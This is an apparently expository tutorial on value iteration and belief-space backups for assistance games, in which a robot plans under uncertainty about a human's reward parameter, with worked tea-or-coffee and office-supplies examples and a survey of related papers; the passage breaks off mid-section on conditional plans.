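# Value iteration when the reward depends on a human parameter the agent cannot observe

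## The problem: acting for a human whose reward function is unknown

Value iteration is a method for choosing actions when each choice affects what an agent can do and gain later. It needs a description of how the world responds to actions and a reward function, which scores what happens at each step. An agent acting on someone else's behalf often lacks the reward function because it has at best a rough idea of what that person wants. One remedy is to include in the reward function a parameter θ that stands for the person's goal or taste. The agent then uses a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and judges its actions by their average value under that distribution. The person, who knows θ, is usually called the human and the agent the robot, even when the robot is software.

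### Markov decision processes and the ordinary backup

In the ordinary case, the reward function is known. The standard model of an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition model T(s′ | s, a), and a reward function R(s, a). The transition model gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward function gives the expected immediate reward for taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent may be quite unsure what its actions will do, but it always observes which state it is in.

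A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the state alone, or also on how many steps remain, since an agent on its last move often has reason to act differently from one with forty moves to go. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes for it. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

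Value iteration finds the best achievable values by repeating one update, the backup (also known as the Bellman update):

V_t(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_{t−1}(s′) ]

V_t(s) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get from state s with t steps left. The backup adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states it might lead to, then keeps the largest total. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the backup across all states, extending the horizon by one step with each sweep. If the discount factor γ is below 1, the values approach a limit V*, and choosing the maximising action under V* is optimal from every starting state.

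In practice, one stops value iteration before it converges. Kaelbling and colleagues cite a guarantee that if the last sweep changed every state's value by less than ε, the policy that is greedy for the current values falls short of V* by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state. With ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.18 for γ = 0.9 but could be nearly 2 for γ = 0.99, so an agent that discounts the future less needs more sweeps for the same guarantee.

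A small MDP illustrates the backup. A robot can bring a human tea, bring coffee, or ask which drink the human would like. The robot knows that the human wants tea. Bringing tea earns +10 and bringing coffee earns −10, and either ends the task. Asking earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first sweep, the three actions have values of 10, −10 and −1, so the starting state has a value of 10. On the second sweep, the value of asking rises to −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but the state's value stays at 10, so value iteration has converged. Because the robot already knows what the human wants, asking would only lose it two points, one from the penalty for asking and one from the delay.

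### A reward function with an unknown parameter

The reward is now R(s, a; θ), where θ stays fixed during the task and only the human knows it. θ can be anything that determines the reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ is the complete grid of blocks in the finished house. They suggest that for a programming assistant, θ could be the set of tests that the code should pass. θ can also be a single number. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that makes office supplies for a human. Their θ lies between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are together worth θp + (1 − θ)q.

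People are bad at writing down reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal. But a robot that watched someone head for the coffee machine every morning, and then adopted the reward function it had inferred, would end up trying to get coffee for itself. Writing the reward as R(s, a; θ) avoids this problem, because the robot's objective is always the human's reward, and evidence changes only the robot's estimate of that reward.

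The estimate takes the form of a belief, written b, which is nothing more than a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The belief before some piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. The evidence comes mainly from what the human does, and to use it the robot needs a human model: an assumption π_H(a_H | s, θ) about how likely each human action a_H is in state s for each θ. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

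b′(θ) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ″ π_H(a_H | s, θ″) b(θ″)

A human action that is equally likely under every θ does not change the robot's belief about θ. The more the likelihoods differ, the more the belief changes, so the same action can teach the robot a lot or nothing, depending on the human model.

A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the human under the true θ. As β falls towards 0, the human acts at random, and as β grows without limit, the human takes only the best actions, choosing evenly among ties (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

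The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an existing framework that extends the MDP to problems where part of the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that bear on it. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent's belief about the state is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it correctly, the full record of past actions and observations gives no further information about the current state. Most textbook POMDPs hide some fact about the world, such as which corridor a robot is in, and take the reward function as given. But one can also treat θ as a hidden part of the state that never changes, and then run value iteration over beliefs instead of states.

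Exact calculation is possible here only under the simplifying assumption that θ is fixed and comes from a set of possibilities specified in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) argues that this assumption is wrong for conversation. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for cake ingredients may decide only later on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later still rule out dairy. The paper replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow and shrink during the dialogue. This makes exact inference intractable, and the paper does not claim that its method is optimal or that it converges.

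### The assistance game

So far the human has appeared only as a source of evidence. An assistance game makes the human a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), by a tuple:

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, which both players see.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
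- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the transition model, which now depends on both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players share.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, a joint distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know.
- γ is the discount factor.

The initial state s₀ and the reward parameter θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and act, each sees what the other did, and the state changes. In CIRL the two act at the same time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human act first, so the robot can use the human's action to update its belief before choosing its own. Because the players share one reward function, both benefit whenever knowing more helps the robot earn a higher reward, so the reward function doesn't need a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

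The robot shares the human's reward but does not see it. Its policy may depend on past states and both players' past actions, but not on past rewards. If it saw the rewards, it could often work out θ from them and ignore the human. Other models make different assumptions about who sees what. In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, the human does not know the reward function either and has to learn it by trying options, while the robot sees which options the human tries but not the resulting rewards. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant does see the reward after each round, but θ may be different in every round, so the assistant can infer little from past rewards about what the human wants now. Over many rounds, it can still learn how best to respond to each of the human's signals.

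### A best response and an optimal pair

"Solving" an assistance game can mean two things. Both start from the joint return of a human policy π_H and a robot policy π_R:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

The expectation runs over the draw of θ and the starting state, the players' choices and the transitions.

If π_H is fixed, a robot policy that maximises J is a best response to it. The human's behaviour is then part of the environment, and the robot faces a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit this equivalence to Shah and colleagues, train their Minecraft assistant this way with a model of human players.

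Alternatively, one can look for an optimal pair of policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In an optimal pair, the human may plan around the robot's belief and give up some immediate reward to make θ clearer to the robot. Finding the best joint policy for several players with private information is in general extremely hard, but here θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem therefore reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and parameter. The reduced problem is easier to solve, but it has a much larger set of actions, because each action now includes an instruction to the human for every possible θ.

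The optimal pair does at least as well as any robot policy paired with any human. But a robot built for the optimal pair may not do well with an actual person, because the calculation treats both players as programmable, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say is infeasible in reality. A best response doesn't require a programmable human, but the designer must get π_H roughly right.

### Where the framework came from

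The best-response version is older. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described it in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a 2007 conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 2014. Their assistant watches someone pursue a goal and chooses helpful actions to keep the overall cost low. The person's goal is the hidden state of a POMDP, and the 2014 model is called a hidden-goal MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count it as a special case of CIRL in which θ picks out a goal state, with one important difference: Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, so the human has no reason to teach the assistant. In CIRL, introduced in 2016, the human is a decision-maker whose reward depends on what the robot learns.

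*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the approach with its main alternative, reward learning. A reward learner first estimates the reward function and then acts on the estimate, whereas an assistant does both at once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the assistant can satisfy the human's preferences better. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, examples for years had around ten possible values of θ or fewer, while their own Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

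### Tea or coffee

Two possible values are enough to show how the averaging works. Take the robot that fetches drinks and remove its knowledge of what the human wants. Now θ is either tea or coffee, and the robot's belief is a single number p, its probability that the human wants tea. The rewards are these:

| Robot's action | Reward if θ is tea | Reward if θ is coffee | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
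| Bring tea | +10 | −10 | The task ends |
| Bring coffee | −10 | +10 | The task ends |
| Ask | −1 | −1 | The human answers, and the robot chooses again |

Each time the robot asks, the human answers correctly with probability 0.8, whichever drink the human wants and whatever the human answered before. As before, γ = 0.9, so each question multiplies the value of any later reward by 0.9.

The human is modeled entirely by a 0.8 probability of giving the right answer. Because this probability is fixed, the agent faces a best-response problem. The model also fits a Boltzmann-rational human, who gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) if it is worth Δ more to them than the wrong one. This probability equals 0.8 when βΔ is about 1.39.

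The example closely resembles the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise that appears in the teaching slides for Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can listen first for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The hidden variable is the tiger's location rather than the human's θ, but the backup has the same form in both problems.

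The robot cannot see its reward, but this makes no difference here because the first drink ends the task. It would matter a lot if the same human wanted the same drink every morning, because a robot that could see the reward would learn θ from the first cup, whether or not it was the right drink.

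## Averaging the reward when nothing more can be learned

Once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, perhaps because the human has given a few demonstrations and left, its belief b stays the same for the rest of the task. The robot then needs the policy with the highest average value under b. It can find this policy by averaging the reward functions under b and solving a single MDP, instead of solving a separate MDP for every possible θ.

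### Why averaging the reward is enough

Take any fixed policy π. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the robot follows π, and let r_θ be the list of rewards that π earns in each state if the human's parameter is θ. A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so the list of values V_θ satisfies

V_θ = r_θ + γP V_θ, and therefore V_θ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r_θ

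Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, and it equals I + γP + γ²P² + ⋯. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the robot starts in s. So the value of a policy is a sum of rewards weighted by these expected discounted visits, which don't depend on θ.

This makes V_θ linear in r_θ, and averaging over the belief gives

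Σ_θ b(θ) V_θ = (I − γP)⁻¹ Σ_θ b(θ) r_θ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r̄

where r̄ is the mean reward. The left side is the average value of π, which is what the robot is trying to maximise. The right side is the ordinary value of π in an MDP whose reward function is r̄. Since the two sides agree for every policy, the same policy maximises both. The robot can therefore run ordinary value iteration with R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) in place of the known reward.

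For example, suppose the robot that fetches drinks can no longer ask. Its mean reward is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 for bringing tea and 10 − 20p for bringing coffee. If p = 0.7, tea is worth 4 and coffee −4, so it brings tea. If p = 0.5, both are worth 0. No possible human has that reward function, since everyone in the example cares a lot about which drink arrives, but the mean reward can still be used to rank policies.

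Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for MDPs with finitely many states. They score a policy by how far its values fall short of the optimal values for the true reward function, and show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected shortfall. Their theorem is stated for all p-norms, which are ways to combine the shortfalls in different states into one number. The proof works for each state separately and for the sum over states, but not for every norm. For example, the expected largest shortfall also depends on whether shortfalls in different states tend to occur under the same θ, which cannot be determined from the mean reward.

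Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend the result to infinite state spaces in *Supervised Reward Inference*. To justify swapping the order of the averages over reward functions and trajectories, they assume that rewards are bounded and that either γ is below 1 or the rewards stop after a fixed number of steps.

Averaging the reward saves a lot of computation. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, point out that planning with an uncertain reward is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP, as long as the mean reward is easy to compute. Planning is usually much harder when the agent receives no observations. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, cites proofs that finding the best plan for such an agent is NP-hard for a finite horizon and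 undecidable for an infinite discounted one. The robot's problem is easier because it still sees the state of the world at every step, and the only hidden variable, θ, doesn't affect where its actions lead.

Computing the mean reward can be the difficult part. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by averaging many reward functions drawn from the posterior. Small errors in the estimate have a limited effect, because Cohn and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their optimal values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, penalising the squared error of its predictions, so they don't need to write down a human model. The prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean, so with enough data, a flexible enough network and the same kind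 of behaviour at deployment, the network's output converges to the posterior mean reward.

### What the identity assumes

The derivation needs three conditions:

- θ enters only the reward. If θ also changes the transitions, each θ has its own matrix P, and averaging the rewards no longer averages the values.
- No new evidence about θ arrives. If some does, a policy that reacts to it can beat the best policy for the current mean reward.
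- The robot maximises expected return. A criterion that is not linear in the return, such as a risk-averse one, depends on more than the mean reward.

The last condition matters even when there is no risk aversion. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) study language models and other systems that can produce several answers to one request. Ordinary training on a distribution of reward functions often produces average, unspecialised behaviour, because only the mean reward affects the expected return. GX-Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers independently from the policy and count only the best one under each reward function. Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to a different answer and 0 to all others. If n is at least 2, the unique optimal policy gives each of these m answers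 probability 1/m.

For example, suppose p = 0.5 and a robot may bring two drinks, choosing each independently. If it always picks tea, the human gets the right drink half the time. If it picks each drink by a coin flip, at least one of the two is right three quarters of the time. With a single drink, the coin flip would do no better than always picking tea.

Averaging the reward also relies on an assumption about how each possible utility function is represented. Boutilier (2003) discusses the same idea under the name "expected expected utility" and warns that the resulting decisions are sensitive to this representation.

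### Staples and paperclips

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the mean-reward result to an assistance game with two phases. In the learning phase the human and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. Since the robot gets no more evidence during deployment, its best policy maximises the mean reward under the belief it has when deployment begins.

The office-supplies example has one action in each phase. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. As before, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, so θ near 0 means the human mainly wants staples. The robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

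If the robot had to act on the prior alone, it would use the mean θ of 1/2. Making 90 of either item would be worth 45 on average, and making 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot would make 50 of each.

Now suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot knows this rule and sees the human make two staples. Its posterior for θ is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples is now worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, against 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes 90 staples.

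In this case the remaining uncertainty doesn't reduce the reward, because making 90 staples is the best choice for every θ below 4/9. It can reduce the reward if the human makes one of each. The posterior then runs from 1/3 to 2/3 with a mean of 1/2, so the robot makes 50 of each. If θ is really 0.35, making 90 staples would have given a reward of 58.5. The robot gets 8.5 less than that, even though it made the best choice given what it knew.

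Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the mean θ, though they also refer to the mean reward function. The two are equivalent in the office example because the reward is linear in θ, but in general only the mean reward is safe to use. Suppose θ is the number of sugars a human takes, either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the robot gets a reward of 10 for adding the right number and 0 otherwise. A robot that plans with the mean θ adds one sugar and always gets 0. The mean reward is 5 for adding zero sugars, 0 for one and 5 for two, so a robot that plans with the mean reward adds either zero or two.

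### Four averages that are easy to confuse

"Averaging over θ" can describe several different calculations, which can lead to different actions. The office example shows this. Its uniform prior has no most probable θ, so we use a different belief here, with probability 0.4 that θ = 0, 0.3 that θ = 0.7, and 0.3 that θ = 1. The mean θ is 0.51.

| Calculation | What the robot makes | Average value |
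|---|---|---|
| Plan on the mean reward | 50 of each | 50 |
| Plan for the most probable θ | 90 staples | 44.1 |
| Average the optimal policies: draw θ from the belief and act on it | 90 staples with probability 0.4, 90 paperclips with probability 0.6 | 45.2 |
| Average the optimal values | Whatever is best for the true θ | 81.9 |

Making 50 of each is the best choice even though it isn't optimal for any of the three possible humans. A robot that plans for one θ at a time, whether the most probable θ or a random draw, would never choose it. Drawing θ at random also can't do better than the best single policy, since the average value of a random mixture of policies is a weighted average of their values.

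Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for planning with the most probable reward function rather than the posterior mean, because the mean gives weight to infinitely many reward functions that don't fit what the human did. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps to the left end. The optimal policy is to head right from every state. The robot sees an expert do this and has to infer the two end rewards. At the left end, the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the jump, so the robot stays there and collects the small reward forever. The best policy for the most probable reward function matches the expert's.

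This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the average over the belief, whereas Choi and Kim judge the two policies against one true reward function. They also show that the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a region bounded by linear inequalities. Such a region is convex, so if the belief were confined to the region where heading right is optimal, the mean would lie there too. The mean falls outside only because the robot's human model is Boltzmann-rational and so gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert was making mistakes. If the expert really never makes mistakes, it is better to raise β in the human model and keep the mean.

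Experiments have given mixed results. In grid worlds with rewards drawn from a known prior, Choi and Kim found that planning on the most probable reward lost less value than planning on the mean in all four settings where they ran both methods with that prior. The losses were 0.77 against 0.90 in one setting and 0.16 against 2.21 in another. No other method could do better on average than planning on the mean if the belief were correct and the mean exact. But in these experiments the demonstrations came from an optimal expert while the human model allowed for errors, the mean was estimated from samples, and each setting had only ten sets of demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir, using imperfect simulated experts, found that planning on their sampled mean lost substantially less value than an earlier algorithm that picks a single reward function. I think these results are evidence about human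 models and sampling methods, and don't weaken the case for planning on the mean reward.

The average of the optimal values may be more than any policy can achieve. In the table, 81.9 is what the robot would earn on average if someone told it θ before it acted. In one of their proofs, Cohn and colleagues confuse this average with the optimal value of the mean reward. Their theorem implies that two beliefs with the same mean reward must have the same average of optimal values. The drinks robot is a counterexample. At p = 0.5 its mean reward is 0 for either drink, as it would be if the robot knew the human didn't care, but the average of the optimal values is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. The mistake does little harm to their method, which uses only the optimal values of mean rewards, for which the ε/(1 − γ) bound holds.

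### Bounds on the value of learning

Although the average of the optimal values is not a plan, it is useful as a ceiling. This is the average oracle value, and the value of the best policy for the mean reward gives a matching floor. Let V*(b) be the best value the robot can reach from belief b when it may use any evidence that arrives, with the human's behaviour held fixed. Then

max_π Σ_θ b(θ) V_θ^π ≤ V*(b) ≤ Σ_θ b(θ) max_π V_θ^π

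where the policies π on the left ignore any evidence about θ.

The lower bound holds because a robot that receives evidence can ignore it. It can therefore follow any policy on the left-hand side and earn the same amount, so its best policy earns at least as much as the best of those.

The average oracle value is an upper bound on the average value of every policy that learns from evidence, including the best one. For each θ, a robot that already knew θ could do at least as well by copying the policy, so the policy's value is at most the oracle value. The same inequality therefore holds when both values are averaged over θ.

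The two outer expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. The robot must choose one policy for all θ in the left expression, but may choose a different policy for each θ in the right. Hauskrecht obtains the same pair of bounds for a single backup in any POMDP. The exact backup chooses a separate continuation for each observation. Forcing the agent to choose one continuation for all observations gives a lower bound, and letting it choose one for each hidden state gives an upper bound.

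With the original uniform prior, the office example gives 50 on the left and about 67.8 on the right. The gap of 17.8 is the most that any amount of evidence about θ could be worth to the robot. Seeing the human's first action raises the value to (75 + 50 + 75)/3 ≈ 66.7, which closes fifteen sixteenths of that gap. A robot can calculate both bounds before deciding whether learning is worthwhile, and if they are close together, it may as well act on the mean reward.

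A common shortcut is to plan on the mean reward even when evidence will keep arriving. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe this as solving the "mean MDP". The agent plans as though its belief will never change, acts, updates the belief, and plans again. In their setting the transitions are also uncertain, and the agent averages those too. The agent uses any evidence it happens to receive, but planning this way gives it no reason to seek more. Ma and Lee therefore plan with a different reward, a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the action, which puts less weight on the estimated reward when the uncertainty is greater.

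The drinks robot shows how the unmodified shortcut can go wrong. At p = 0.5, bringing either drink is worth 0. If the robot plans as though the answer won't change its belief, asking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so it never asks and brings a drink at random. But if it asked once and brought the drink the human named, it would be right 80% of the time, and the drink would be worth 6 on average. Discounting that by 0.9 and subtracting 1 for asking gives −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4.

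## The backup when the human's actions are evidence about θ

The value of 4.4 came from planning with the belief the robot would have after hearing the answer, rather than the belief it had when it asked. A backup can plan this way for every action and every possible response if it gives a value to each pair (s, b) of world state and belief. The human model π_H(a_H | s, θ) stays fixed, so the human's behaviour depends on the state and on θ, but not on what the robot will infer from it.

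### One backup, step by step

Suppose the robot already has V_{t−1}(s′, b′), the best value with t − 1 steps left, for every state and belief. To find V_t(s, b), it evaluates each of its actions a_R in turn.

1. It averages the immediate reward over its belief and over what the human might do: Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
2. It predicts the human's action by averaging the human model over its belief: Pr(a_H | s, b) = Σ_θ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ).
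3. For each human action, it predicts the next state with T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).
4. For each human action, it works out its new belief by Bayes' rule: b′(θ) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ) / Pr(a_H | s, b).
5. It looks up the value of each new state and belief, averages these values using the probabilities from steps 2 and 3, and multiplies by γ.
6. It adds the results of steps 1 and 5, and keeps the action with the largest total.

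In one equation:

V_t(s, b) = max_{a_R} [ Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_{a_H} Pr(a_H | s, b) Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_{t−1}(s′, b′) ]

On the right-hand side, the belief b appears in the mean reward, the predicted probabilities of the human's actions, and the new belief b′. It doesn't appear in the transition model, because θ has no effect on the next state once both actions are given. For the same reason, the robot learns nothing more about θ from the next state once it has seen the human's action.

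When the drinks robot has p = 0.7 and two steps left, bringing tea is worth 4. If the robot asks, it receives a reward of −1 and hears "tea" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Its belief then rises to 0.56/0.62 ≈ 0.903, and bringing tea is worth 8.06. With probability 0.38 it hears "coffee", its belief falls to 0.368, and bringing coffee is worth 2.63. The probability-weighted average of these two values is 6, so asking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, slightly more than bringing tea at once.

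Step 4 is deterministic given the human's action. As *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out for POMDPs in general, all the randomness in the next belief comes from the next observation.

Step 1 has to average over θ and a_H together because they are correlated. Suppose people who want tea always put out a teacup, people who want coffee always put out a mug, and the reward is 1 if the cup suits the drink and 0 otherwise. The reward is then always 1, but a robot that averaged over cups and drinks separately at p = 0.5 would expect only 0.5. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) studies robots that people physically correct during a task, and calls the resulting POMDP atypical because the corrections are observations that also affect the reward.

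The human model in that work also depends on what the robot is doing, as does the one in the drinks example, where the human answers only if the robot asks. Writing π_H(a_H | s, a_R, θ) covers both cases and leaves the rest of the backup unchanged. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) restricts the assistant to giving advice, which the human is free to reject. The advice affects the next state only through the human's choice, so the assistant predicts the next state by summing over the human's possible responses. The assistant is also unsure about the human's biases, so it includes them in its belief alongside the reward parameters, even though the biases affect the human's behaviour but not the reward. The assistant learns more from advice that different kinds of people would react to very differently, and the backup accounts for this automatically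 because it uses the next value at the updated belief.

The order of play matters too. The equation above is for a robot that chooses before it sees a_H. In the turn-based game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot can choose a different action for each thing the human does, so the maximum moves inside the sum over human actions:

V_t(s, b) = Σ_{a_H} Pr(a_H | s, b) max_{a_R} [ Σ_θ b′(θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_{t−1}(s′, b′) ]

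The office-supplies calculation already had this form: 66.7 was the average of three maxima, one for each batch the human could make.

### Why the state and the belief are enough

The backup doesn't use the history that led to the robot's belief, and including it wouldn't improve the robot's plan. For a given θ, the expected return of any plan for the rest of the task depends only on the current state, because neither the transition model nor the human model depends on earlier states or actions. The robot averages these returns over θ, weighting each by b(θ), the probability of θ given everything the robot has seen. So if two histories end in the same state with the same belief, every plan has the same expected return after both, and the same plan is best.

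In the drinks example, each answer of "tea" multiplies the odds that the human wants tea by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each answer of "coffee" divides them by 4. A robot that has heard "tea, coffee, tea" is therefore in the same position as one that has heard "tea" once. Only the difference between the number of "tea" and "coffee" answers matters. The reward lost by asking earlier questions is the same whatever the robot does next.

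The argument fails if the human's behaviour depends on something outside s and θ. For example, a person might answer carelessly after the third question. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, in this case the number of questions asked so far.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for the full assistance game, showing that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. The human's policy in that pair may respond to the robot's belief, so modelling the human with s and θ alone is a restriction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action. To learn anything from "tea", the robot must know how often someone who wants coffee would have said "tea".

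If its model is correct, the robot cannot gain by convincing itself that the human is easy to please, even though its reward in the backup is an average under its own belief. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this concern about POMDPs and answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the mean reward is the true expected reward. The robot also cannot plan to push its belief in a convenient direction. At p = 0.7, a question moves the belief to 0.903 with probability 0.62 and to 0.368 with probability 0.38, so the expected belief is still 0.7. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any question, as long as the human model is right.

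### A POMDP whose hidden part never changes

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the dynamics of the POMDP that the robot faces when the human model is fixed. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the robot observes the human's action as well as the world state. If the robot takes action a_R, the probability that the human takes a_H and the state becomes (s′, θ′) is

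T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · π_H(a_H | s, θ) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's example, a human in a kitchen wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. If the human picks ingredients based only on the recipe and what is already on the counter, the robot can treat the human as part of the environment, with the choice of meal as a hidden variable. This doesn't work if the human anticipates how the robot will respond, because the probabilities of the human's actions then change with the robot's plan.

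A general POMDP needs a belief over the whole state, but here the robot can see s. *Learning to Trust* (2025) uses a model for such cases, the mixed-observability MDP, to plan with suggestions from a source whose reliability is hidden. The planner stores the visible state directly and keeps a belief only over the hidden part, which saves a lot of computation when the visible part is large. If the drinks robot also had to move around a building with 50 rooms, there would be 100 combinations of room and taste, but its belief would still be the single number p.

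Because θ never changes, the robot's belief about it changes only when the robot gets new evidence. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) defines a class of POMDPs whose hidden variables are constant or change deterministically, and proves that each one is equivalent to a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each value of the hidden parameter. The drinks problem becomes two MDPs. In one, tea earns 10 and the human answers a question with "tea" with probability 0.8; in the other, tea earns −10 and the probability is 0.2. The robot is in one of these MDPs for the whole task and has to work out which.

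The original tiger problem is not in this class, because the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one. Chen and colleagues therefore use a version that ends when the agent opens a door, as the drinks problem ends with the first drink. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) calls a collection of this kind a latent MDP, and considers how an agent can learn to act well when each episode uses a randomly chosen member of the collection.

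### If the robot also sees its rewards

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that the agent in a standard POMDP chooses actions from past observations and actions, but work on reinforcement learning in POMDPs often lets the agent use past rewards as well. This amounts to treating rewards as observations.

Rewards that depend on θ are evidence about it, so if the robot sees a reward r after each step, Bayes' rule gets another factor:

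b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · Pr(r | s, a_H, a_R, θ) · b(θ)

The backup must also average over the rewards the robot might see. If the reward has no random part, the extra factor is 1 for every θ that would have produced r and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the drinks robot serves the same human at every step, forever. If it knew the human's taste, it would earn 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it doesn't know the taste but sees its rewards, it can bring the drink the human more likely prefers and correct itself afterwards. At p = 0.5 the first cup is worth 0 on average and the later ones are worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. At any other p the first cup is worth more than 0. Asking first is worth at most −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, even if the human always answers correctly, so a robot that sees its rewards should never ask. If it can't see its rewards and the human doesn't react to the drink, it can learn the human's taste only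 by asking.

### Conditional plans and α-vectors

The backup has to find a value for each of infinitely many beliefs. This is possible because the robot has only finitely many plans to choose from when a finite number of steps remain.

A conditional plan consists of an action now and a further plan for each observation that may follow. In a cooking example from Malik and colleagues, the robot first adds meat. If the human then adds bread, the robot adds a second slice; if the human adds tomatoes, the robot adds more tomatoes; if the human adds meat, the robot adds nothing.

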